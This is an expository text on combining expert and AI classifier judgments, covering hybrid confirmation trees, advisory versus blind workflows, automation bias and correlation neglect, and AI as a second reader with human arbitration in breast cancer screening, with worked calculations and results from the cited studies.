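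The two experts need not be equally skilled. Suppose a junior dermatologist is right 70% of the time, a senior one 90% and the classifier 80%. If their errors are independent, the tree is right 90.2% of the time whichever dermatologist goes first, because the final answer is the majority of the same three judgments. But if the senior dermatologist goes second, she reads only 38% of the lesions instead of all of them. Berger and colleagues recommend this order in *Beyond AI advice* because skilled experts are scarce and expensive.

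These calculations assume that the errors are independent. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning several parties' calibrated probabilities into a two-label answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. For example, suppose two experts and a classifier judge ten lesions. All three are right about seven, and a different pair is wrong about each of the other three. Each judge is then right about eight lesions, but the tree is right about only seven. The human-preferred rule avoids this risk because it always defers to the same expert. Peng and colleagues see one way to combine judgments with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. An expert who overrules the classifier only for broken legs comes close to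 this.

### Results from six data sets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on real errors, using the six data sets in which they also measured dependence. For every case they formed all ordered pairs of people, put the machine's answer between the two, and recorded whether the tree's final answer was right and how many people it needed. They compared the results with three-person votes among the same people, using up to 25,000 combinations per case.

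| Data set | Cases | People | Gain over three-human vote, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, magnified images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 (7.9 to 12.8) |
| Skin lesions, ordinary images | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 (5.6 to 11.3) |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 (3.5 to 12.6) |
| Rearrest of defendants | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 (8.4 to 12.3) |
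| ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 (2.8 to 6.3) |

The tree was more accurate than the three-human vote in all six and needed fewer human judgments, from 28% fewer in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to 44% fewer for rearrest. It was also more accurate than votes among 15 people.

The reported gains use the machine threshold at which the tree did best on each data set, and a human vote has no threshold to adjust. This could have exaggerated the tree's advantage. To check, the researchers chose the threshold on four fifths of the cases, tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The differences hardly changed.

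In all six data sets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. The tree departs from the machine's answer only when two people jointly contradict it, so in every data set, pairs of people who overruled the machine were wrong more often than they were right.

The 2023 paper reported the opposite for skin lesions, where the tree outperformed the algorithm, although the later study trained its skin classifier by the same procedure. The choice of threshold may explain the difference. The average over all participants may also hide some highly skilled pairs who were right to overrule the algorithm, as the 2024 study by Berger and colleagues suggests.

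In the ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice*, when the first human wrongly contradicted the AI, the second supported the AI 71% of the time. When the first human rightly contradicted the AI, the second did so too in only 47% of cases, probably because the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. On these averages, the second human settled about 62% of disputes correctly. Always preferring the first human would have settled 38% correctly, and always preferring the AI about 62%, so on average the second human added no accuracy over following the AI. The tree did beat the AI in some of the ten data sets, however.

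### What keeping a human in the decision costs

The six data sets would support letting the machine decide alone if only accuracy on test cases mattered. But Berger and colleagues recommend the tree for settings where people are unwilling or not allowed to let a machine do so. Many patients want a human decision on serious matters, some laws require one, and even advanced systems fail in unexpected ways. In those settings, the alternatives to the tree are a single expert and the human vote, and the tree beat both in every data set.

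The six comparisons may also make people look worse against the machines than they would in a clinic. The dermatologists saw only images and could not ask a patient whether a mole had grown. In four of the data sets, the people were online participants, most with no special training. The deepfake detector had won the competition that supplied its test videos, and the researchers chose the machine for each forecasting data set because it had performed best there. A machine chosen for its success on one set of questions will usually do somewhat worse on others.

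But newer models are likely to make the problem worse. The language model in the ForecastBench comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024, and far stronger ones have followed. If errors are independent, each extra point of classifier accuracy raises the tree's accuracy by only 2*p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>) points, which is never more than half a point and is about a third of a point with 80% experts. Two such experts would wrongly overrule even a perfect classifier in 4% of cases. The better the classifier, the more accuracy a clinic loses by letting two people overrule it based on their labels alone.

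In return for that loss, the clinic gets protection against failures that the test data did not contain, such as the new camera in the earlier example. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a clinic that relies on it alone loses 30 points, while the tree with two experts who are each 70% accurate falls only from 86.8% to 74.2%. Whether this protection is worth losing 3.2 points of accuracy when the classifier works normally, and doing 1,340 readings per 1,000 lesions, depends on how often such failures happen and how quickly the clinic would otherwise notice them. The six data sets contain no such change, so they can't be used to decide this.

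The tree also changes which errors a clinic may have to account for. If the experts and the classifier are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, the tree reverses the first expert's answer on 160 of 1,000 lesions. The first expert was wrong on 128 of these and right on the other 32. A patient in the second group could later find in their file a correct diagnosis that the clinic had set aside. The human-preferred rule avoids such cases, but it also leaves the first expert's 128 mistakes uncorrected. Those 128 patients are less likely to complain, since their files contain no human opinion that contradicts the final answer.

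### Requiring one positive or two

The classifier's threshold affects both the number and the kind of errors the tree makes. At thresholds of 0 and 1, the classifier gives every lesion the same label, so the final answer depends only on the two experts. At 0, the classifier labels every lesion malignant, and the final answer is "benign" only if both experts say so. At 1, the classifier labels every lesion benign, and the final answer is "malignant" only if both experts say so.

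Economists call these two arrangements polyarchy and hierarchy. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared them as ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project goes ahead in a polyarchy if any one person approves it, but in a hierarchy only if everyone in the chain does. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they also weighed the benefit of more evaluations against their cost.

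Between the extremes, the tree's formula applies separately to patients with and without the condition. Suppose each expert detects a share *s*<sub>E</sub> of malignant lesions and the classifier detects *s*<sub>C</sub>. If their errors are independent given the truth, the tree detects *s*<sub>E</sub>² + 2*s*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>E</sub>)*s*<sub>C</sub>. Substituting false-alarm rates for these shares gives the tree's false-alarm rate. The next table assumes that each expert detects 80% of malignant lesions and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign ones, with plausible figures for the classifier.

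| Classifier's threshold | Classifier finds | Classifier's false alarms | Tree finds | Tree's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hierarchy) | 0% | 0% | 64% | 1% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Low | 95% | 40% | 94.4% | 8.2% |
| 0 (polyarchy) | 100% | 100% | 96% | 19% |

With a high threshold, the tree finds as many malignant lesions as a single expert and raises about a seventh as many false alarms. With a low threshold, it finds nearly as many as the polyarchy with less than half the false alarms. The low threshold could suit a screening programme, where the main concern is missing cancers, and the high one could suit an investor who mainly wants to avoid bad projects. Experts find it much harder to adjust their standards this precisely, and a human vote gives only one combination of hits and false alarms. In all six data sets, Berger and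 colleagues found at least one threshold at which the tree had more hits and fewer false alarms than the three-human vote.

The threshold also affects the number of readings. If 1% of patients have the condition, the first expert in the table gives a positive answer for 10.7% of all patients. With a threshold of 1, only these patients need a second reading, for an average of 1.11 readings per patient. With a threshold of 0, everyone else needs a second reading instead, and the average is 1.89. When a condition is rare, a rule that accepts a single positive therefore takes much more expert time than one that requires two.

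## Does agreement count if the expert has seen the classifier's answer?

Under AI-as-advisor, a doctor sees the software's answer before deciding. If the doctor then gives the same answer, the patient's file contains two matching labels, just as it would under a consensus rule. But the labels may match only because the doctor followed the software.

### How copying weakens a match

Suppose again that the expert and the classifier are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. An expert who hasn't seen the classifier's answer agrees with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Now suppose the expert sees each answer first and copies it in half the cases. The expert then agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the classifier's accuracy when the two agree falls from 94.1% to 85.7%. An expert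 who always copies agrees with every answer, so the ratio is 1 and agreement is no evidence that the classifier is right.

These are the opinion-leader model's figures for a kappa of 0.5, except that here the experts actually copy some of the classifier's answers. Coverage rises from 68% to 84%, so a clinic that tracks only how often its experts agree with its classifier could mistake copying for progress.

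Experts may also be more selective and change their minds mainly when the classifier is right. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the classifier's right and wrong answers that the expert would have agreed with anyway. When the expert's own view differs, let *h* be the chance of switching to a right answer and *f* the chance of switching to a wrong one. If experts never abandon a view that the classifier shares, the likelihood ratio after exposure is

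[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] / [*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

This is higher than the blind ratio, *a*/*b*, only if

*h*/*f* > *a*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *a*)].

For the 80% expert, the right-hand side is 16, so seeing the classifier's answer would make this expert's agreement better evidence only if the expert were more than 16 times as likely to accept a correction as a mistake.

Anchoring is the pull of an answer that someone has already seen. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion too much weight against one's own evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was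 wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The rating scale has more than two categories, so some wrong ratings may have differed from the suggestion. If most of them matched it, the inexperienced readers agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with right ones, and their agreement was almost no evidence that a suggestion was right.

People follow bad advice from other people too. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A tie-breaker should therefore see neither the classifier's answer nor the first expert's.

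### Blind, sequential and advisory workflows

A clinic can arrange the two judgments in three ways:

- In a blind workflow, the expert and the classifier answer separately, and the expert sees the classifier's answer only after the case is closed, if at all.
- In a sequential workflow, the expert records an answer, then sees the classifier's and may revise.
- In an advisory workflow, the expert sees the classifier's answer before giving any.

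In a sequential workflow, the expert answers once before seeing the classifier's answer and again afterward. Only the first answer can be used in a consensus rule. If the clinic's software overwrites it with the second, the clinic loses its independent check and can't tell from its records which cases the expert and classifier agreed on from the start.

When an expert sees the classifier's answer before giving their own, the clinic has no record of what the expert would have said without it, but it can ask the expert to judge the case again later with the classifier's answer hidden. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 33 radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, at least two weeks apart. The radiologists' answers moved towards the predictions when they could see them, but not when they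 had seen them only in an earlier session. Two weeks was apparently long enough for the earlier predictions to stop influencing their answers.

### Human answers with and without a model's prediction

An older experiment shows how seeing a model's output changes people's answers to the same images. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers used 80 images that their model had deferred because its score fell in an uncertain range, and chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant answered 20 images under each of four conditions, seeing the model's prediction, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

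People were right 58.4% of the time when they were told neither the model's prediction nor that it had deferred, and 61.9% when they were told only that it had deferred. Averaged over the conditions with and without the note about deferral, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. A clinic might get a similar benefit by telling a tie-breaker that a case is disputed while hiding who gave which label, though the experiment did not test this.

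The paper reports that people agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong. Both figures come from the trials with neither message, so they measure blind agreement. The likelihood ratio is 0.696 / 0.449, or 1.55, so a match would raise the chance that the model is right from 50% to 61%. The ratio is low partly because people and the model tended to fail on the same images.

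The paper does not give these agreement rates for people who saw the prediction, but they can be estimated from its accuracy figures. People shown neither message were right on 50.6% of the images the model got wrong, which implies about 66.2% of those it got right. They therefore agreed with the model about 1.34 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong (66.2 / 49.4). This blind ratio is lower than the 1.55 from the agreement rates, probably because those rates are averaged over images and the accuracy figures over participants. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong, which reduces the ratio to 71.3 / 58.1, or 1.23.

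Bondi and colleagues explain the larger loss by the fact that people already disagreed more often with the model's wrong answers, so more of them could be persuaded. Without the prediction, people disagreed with about 34% of the model's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. By the figures above, seeing the prediction turned a net 15% of disagreements into agreement when the model was right and 17% when it was wrong, so people hardly distinguished good predictions from bad ones.

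The images were unusually hard, since the researchers had set the model to defer on only 1% of cases. The participants had no special training, and they followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or for experts, so the experiment is better evidence of how seeing the model's answer can do harm than of how much harm to expect in a clinic.

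### Advice compared with a blind tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Beyond AI advice*, between AI-as-advisor and the hybrid confirmation tree. In the tree, a second human who has seen neither answer decides when the first human and the AI disagree. The ten data sets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes and news headlines. For AI-as-advisor, Berger and colleagues used the answers people gave after seeing the AI's, and for the tree they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without advice.

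The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The difference comes entirely from cases where the human and the AI initially disagreed.

| Initial disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised human ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, human wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
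| AI wrong, human right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People advised by the AI mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. This made them much better than the tie-breakers at rejecting the AI's mistakes and much worse at accepting its corrections. On these averages, the tree gains 7.8 points where the AI is right and loses 4.3 where it is wrong, for a net gain of 3.5 points, roughly in line with the pooled estimate. At the same rates, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were wrong in more than about 53% of disputes. It would also be the worse choice where accepting an AI's mistake does much more harm than rejecting its correct answer.

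The averages also show that agreement was less informative after people saw the AI's advice. Without advice, people agreed with 73% of the AI's right answers and 43% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. With advice, they agreed with 82% and 55%, a ratio of 1.5. For advice to have made agreement more informative, people would have had to be about 3.5 times as likely to accept a correction from the AI as to accept a mistake, but they were only 1.7 times as likely (34% against 20%). Agreement rose from about 66% of cases to 76%, but the AI was right in only 73% of the added matches, compared with 77% of all cases.

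More skilled people gained less from the tree. In the five data sets where the same people answered with and without advice, the tree's lead was 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. Part of the large gain for weak performers must come from passing their disputed cases to someone more accurate.

The tree was usually more accurate than the AI's advice, even when the advice came with explanations. Four of the data sets included explanations, such as highlighted words in a review, in a total of 16 versions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three of those came from the fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time.

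### When advice beats a second opinion

Berger and colleagues explain these results with signal detection theory, which describes how well someone separates a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The chance of accepting it, *h*, is the hit rate, and the chance of accepting wrong advice, *f*, is the false-alarm rate. Two quantities summarise them:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2,

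where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first, *d*′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is 0 if they can't. The second, *c*, measures reluctance, and is positive if they tend to reject advice of either kind. The average rates of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and rejected most of both.

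If the human's first judgment and the AI's are independent, the accuracy of an advised expert is

*p*<sub>E</sub>*p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*p*<sub>C</sub>*h*.

The tree's formula has the same three parts, but *p*<sub>E</sub> replaces both 1 − *f* and *h*, because a second expert settles the disputes that an advised expert would settle alone. If expert and classifier are equally accurate, advice does better than the tree exactly when the average of *h* and 1 − *f* is higher than *p*<sub>E</sub>. The observed rates of 34% and 80% average 57%, so advice would do better only for experts who are right less than 57% of the time. To match the tree, an expert who is right 80% of the time and has no bias for or against advice would have to accept 80% of the corrections and only 20% of the classifier's mistakes, a *d*′ of about 1.7.

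Advice can also lead to higher accuracy than the tree without any such skill, if the classifier is much better than the human. On the hotel reviews, where the model was right 87% of the time, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 69.5%. Someone who accepted a random half of all contrary advice would reach 69%, and someone who accepted all of it would reach 87%. Showing people the model's answer can therefore improve their final answers while making their agreement useless as evidence, since someone who accepts all advice agrees with every answer the model gives.

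When the human is better than the AI, advice beats the tree only if the human is generally sceptical of the advice but still recognises the rare good correction. The model correctly predicted the winner in 37 of 41 comparisons, including those with explanations and those for people of different skill levels.

### Is it blindness or the second human that helps?

In this comparison, the tree could call on an extra person to break ties, whereas advised people worked alone. It did so in 22% of cases for the book reviews and in up to 49% for the hotel reviews. With disputes in about a third of cases and a gain of 4.45 points, a clinic would pay for roughly seven extra readings to get one more right answer.

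A fairer comparison would let an expert who has seen the AI's answer consult a colleague who hasn't, whenever the expert still disagrees with the AI. If tie-breakers did as well on these remaining disagreements as on disagreements in general, the averages in the table imply about 78% accuracy for this arrangement and 77% for the tree. It would also need about 24 second readings per 100 cases instead of the tree's 34. The remaining disagreements might be harder than the rest, and nobody in the ten data sets worked this way. Still, the calculation leaves open whether the tree did better in the earlier comparison because its first expert hadn't seen the AI's answer or because it had a second expert.

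The study is also a reanalysis, so none of its tie-breakers knew that they were settling a dispute. People who know this may take more care or feel pressure to agree with a colleague. In the deepfake and rearrest data, participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds than people who see the prediction first. The rearrest study also had a version that showed the prediction first, but Berger and colleagues left it out. Their results for these two data sets therefore apply more to a sequential workflow than to a purely advisory one.

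The analytical model assumes that all errors are independent, which would make tie-breakers equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. The actual tie-breakers were much less accurate when it was wrong, so the formula overestimates how often a second human will catch the AI's mistakes. This matters less for predicting which arrangement performs best, as the 37 correct predictions suggest, than for estimating how reliable the tree's answers will be.

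### How people interpret agreement

Someone who sees two matching answers also has to judge how much evidence the match provides. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by asking 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement between them was no evidence that the combined verdict was right.

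People still treated agreement as evidence. When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, displaying them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts differed, displaying them changed almost nothing, although the researchers had expected the largest benefit there.

The same figures show that a participant's own agreement was weak evidence that the advice was right. When the separate verdicts matched but participants couldn't see them, the likelihood ratio for agreement was 70.8 / 62.5, or 1.13. When participants could see the verdicts, it fell to 80 / 75, or 1.07, so their agreement raised the chance that the advice was right only from 75% to 76%. The participants were laypeople, they never learned whether they had been right, and only eight of the cars with matching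 verdicts had wrong advice. Still, a hospital that shows a senior doctor the note "two readers agree" should expect it to persuade the doctor whether or not the two readings were independent.

Agarwal and colleagues found a related error among professionals. In their full experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. When the radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the AI's estimate made them more accurate when it put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

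To explain this, the researchers estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. A perfect reasoner would multiply the odds from their own reading by the likelihood ratio of whatever the AI adds to it. The model that fitted the radiologists best was instead

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)<sup>0.88</sup> × (likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate)<sup>0.26</sup>,

with a likelihood ratio that ignores any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The low exponent of 0.26 means that they gave the AI too little weight. Ignoring the overlap means that they counted shared evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect.

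The two errors can push the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and both the radiologist and the AI put the chance at 30% for one X-ray. If they have noticed the same hazy patch and the AI adds nothing else, the right answer is still 30%. If their evidence is independent, it is 62%. By the fitted formula, the radiologist would say about 40%, which is too high if all the evidence is shared and too low if none of it is. The AI's estimate of 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap takes it as new evidence of disease.

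This experiment used the average opinion of five chest radiologists as the correct answer, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. It therefore could not detect errors that radiologists generally share. The main results held under several other ways of determining the correct answer, but these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the mammogram readers gave its wrong suggestions far too much weight. The experiments differed in many ways, including that the radiologists saw probabilities and the mammogram readers saw a definite rating. The format alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received plain recommendations and also gave them too little weight. A clinic can't assume that its own experts will make one error or the other.

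Double counting would be reduced if the classifier and the expert relied on different evidence. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers in the radiology study, suggests training AI systems to focus on information that the human isn't already using. Such a system might be less accurate alone, but its agreement with an expert who hadn't seen its answer would be stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

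*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI advice harms people who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If they share little evidence, the human gains from seeing even a weak AI's answer. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, because the harm from counting shared evidence twice outweighs the benefit of the little new evidence, and only a stronger AI helps. With high overlap, it is never best for the human to decide with the AI's advice. The human should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong enough.

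Hiding the AI's answer reduces accuracy in some workflows, however. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested several arrangements for checking whether statements were true. When the AI settled the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing people its estimate made no detectable difference to accuracy. When people decided every case, showing them the estimate made them significantly more accurate. A clinic where the expert's answer always stands would therefore lose useful information by hiding the AI's answer from the expert. A consensus rule loses less, because it still compares the classifier's answer with the expert's after both have judged the case.

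## How has the rule performed in medical screening?

Breast screening programmes compared two readers' answers long before one of the readers could be a classifier. In double reading, two trained readers each examine a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Their answer normally stands if they agree, and otherwise one or more readers settle the case in arbitration. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, cite evidence that double reading finds 6% to 15% more cancers while keeping recalls low. But double reading requires two experts for every woman, and Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the United Kingdom's shortage of radiologists at 30%.

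If an AI replaces the second reader, double reading becomes a consensus rule in which human arbitrators settle disagreements. Unlike the second human in the hybrid confirmation tree, the arbitrators see both earlier answers.

Some British centres also arbitrate recalls that both readers agree on, so agreement settles the case only when both readers decide against recall. This makes sense because cancer is so rare that many agreed recalls are false alarms. Even after arbitration, only about one in five women recalled in the study by Warren and colleagues had cancer.

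Two human readers are not always independent. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. An AI that judges only the images can't copy that decision, so it should be a more independent check, but it will also disagree with the first reader more often.

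### Human arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues tested the arrangement on past mammograms from 45,602 women, using an AI made by Google. One arm of the study combined the decisions of the two original readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall.

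The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers, which are found between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening three years later. After arbitration, the human-plus-AI arm had recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer and the two-human arm 48.0%. The overall recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%. The differences were too small to show that either arm was better, but the AI arm met the study's requirement of being no more than five percentage points worse.

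Each woman whose images the AI could process needed one human reading instead of two. The AI could not process 8.7% of cases, such as women with breast implants, so human readings fell by 46% overall. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at the first centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the second. The second increase was smaller partly because that centre already arbitrated every recall, and its human readers flagged more women to begin with.

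Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a smaller saving of about a third at each centre.

The next table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of women. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two readers recommended a recall, and "recalled" means that the arbitrators or the centre's agreement rule confirmed it.

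| Group | Flagged by two humans | Recalled | Flagged by human or AI | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,570 | 5,300 | 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two humans had. Arbitration reduced that difference to nine. It also removed enough false alarms that the AI arm ended with slightly fewer than the human arm. The first row favours the humans because it contains only cancers that the original readers had found.

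The table also shows how reliable an agreed "no recall" was. Two humans agreed not to recall about 41,300 women, of whom 320 (1 in 130) had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. A human and the AI agreed not to recall about 39,800 women, of whom 250 (1 in 160) had or developed cancer in that period. Agreement between a human and the AI was a little more reliable, but partly because the AI flagged more women, which left fewer in the agreed group.

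### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

In the AI arm, arbitrators dismissed 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the AI had flagged. The AI had flagged 93 of them, and only the human had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, 13 had cancers that the original readers had found at the time, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. The AI alone may have flagged somewhat fewer than 93, because the second centre also arbitrated recalls on which the human and the AI agreed.

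The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They spared about 25 of these women a recall for every AI-flagged cancer they dismissed.

Misplaced marks could explain some of the dismissals. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the AI had recalled the right woman but marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had good reason to reject the recall. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, so a misplaced mark can't explain the dismissal.

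The other explanations are less certain. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier images, so arbitrators may have dismissed an area it flagged because the area had not changed since the earlier mammograms. The software also did not show its confidence scores, so arbitrators could not tell a high score from one that barely passed the threshold.

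### Five services, but not a separate group of women

Kelly and colleagues tested the same AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five services. The AI alone flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, but it raised slightly more false alarms. With the AI as second reader, the number of human readings would have fallen by 46.4%, while arbitrations would have risen by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would have fallen by 32.1%, if each arbitration is again counted as five readings.

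They also estimated that the AI would raise cancer detection before arbitration by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on which cases a service arbitrates. In the London data, the human and the AI flagged 17% more cancers than two humans before arbitration, but the gain fell to less than 3% afterwards. The estimated gain at the five services is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

The two studies almost certainly include many of the same women. One service in the larger study had 169 cancers found at screening, 68 interval cancers and 112 found at the next screening, the same numbers as the first London centre. Another service's counts matched the second centre's except for eight extra cancers found at screening. The studies also share an image database and a trial registration, and Kelly and colleagues call the arbitration study a companion to theirs. If those two services are the London centres,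 they supply about 39% of the women in the larger study. Google employees helped write both papers.

Kelly and colleagues also compared the cancers each arrangement would miss. The human and the AI missed 40 that two humans detected, including 35 that the researchers classed as higher-risk (invasive or high-grade). The human and the AI detected 231 that two humans missed, including 215 higher-risk cancers. The extra cancers the AI found were therefore not mainly harmless, though arbitrators might have dismissed many of them.

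In London, most of the missed cancers that the original readers had found were dismissed at arbitration. Of the 352 cancers, the first reader and the AI both missed only three, while the arbitrators dismissed another 24. The arbitrators in the two-human arm dismissed 26.

### How researchers simulate arbitration

In most studies of AI as a second reader, researchers use the original decisions on each mammogram to guess what an arbitrator would have decided, rather than having anyone arbitrate again. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 with 275,900 sets of mammograms from seven sites in Britain and Hungary, using an AI made by Kheiron, which employed several of the researchers.

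When the first reader and the AI disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision, or the second reader's decision if there had been no arbitration. In most cases without arbitration, the two human readers had agreed, so the second reader's decision repeated the first reader's. If both humans had missed a cancer that the AI flagged, the simulation therefore automatically overruled the AI. In these cases it was in effect testing the human-preferred rule.

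The simulated arbitration removed most of the AI's chances to find cancers earlier. The AI had flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 remained flagged after arbitration. It had also flagged 177 cancers that were found at the next screening, of which 37 remained. At the British sites, the arrangement detected 8.6 cancers per 1,000 screenings, compared with 8.8 for two human readers. Arbitrations rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%, and the arrangement saved an estimated 30.0% to 44.8% of total work.

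Sharma and colleagues regard their detection figures as a lower bound, since real arbitrators might accept more of the AI's warnings. But in London, real arbitrators upheld the AI's flags for only about a quarter of the interval and next-screening cancers it had flagged, barely more than the 22% in the simulation. The studies tested different AIs on different women, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

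Simulated arbitration can also hide false alarms, because it removes every one that the AI raised after two humans had agreed on "no recall". The London arbitrators, however, upheld 817 of the AI's recalls of women without cancer, though the first reader may have flagged some of these women too. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) cites work by Marinovich and colleagues which found that simulations understate the AI's effects on detection and recalls.

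### The threshold and the arbitration load

Sossavi and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of 13 studies, with about 1.03 million screenings, that the number of arbitrations depends strongly on the AI's threshold. In an Australian study, arbitrations rose by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one. In a Danish study, they rose by 78% when the researchers set the threshold to match a human reader's sensitivity and by 38% when they set it to match the reader's specificity. A Swedish team chose its threshold to keep the number of cases for discussion the same as with two human readers.

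Too low a threshold can use up much of the time the AI saves. In the Australian study, the lower threshold raised the share of cases needing arbitration by 15 percentage points. If each arbitration takes as long as five readings, this adds 0.75 readings per woman, while replacing the second reader saves one. The higher threshold raised the share by 5 points, which adds 0.25 readings per woman.

A stricter threshold can also miss more cancers. The Danish arrangement found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women with the threshold that matched sensitivity and 5.13 with the stricter one, which matched specificity. Two human readers found 5.74. The stricter threshold kept recalls at 2.7%, the same as for two human readers, while the other raised them to 3.4%.

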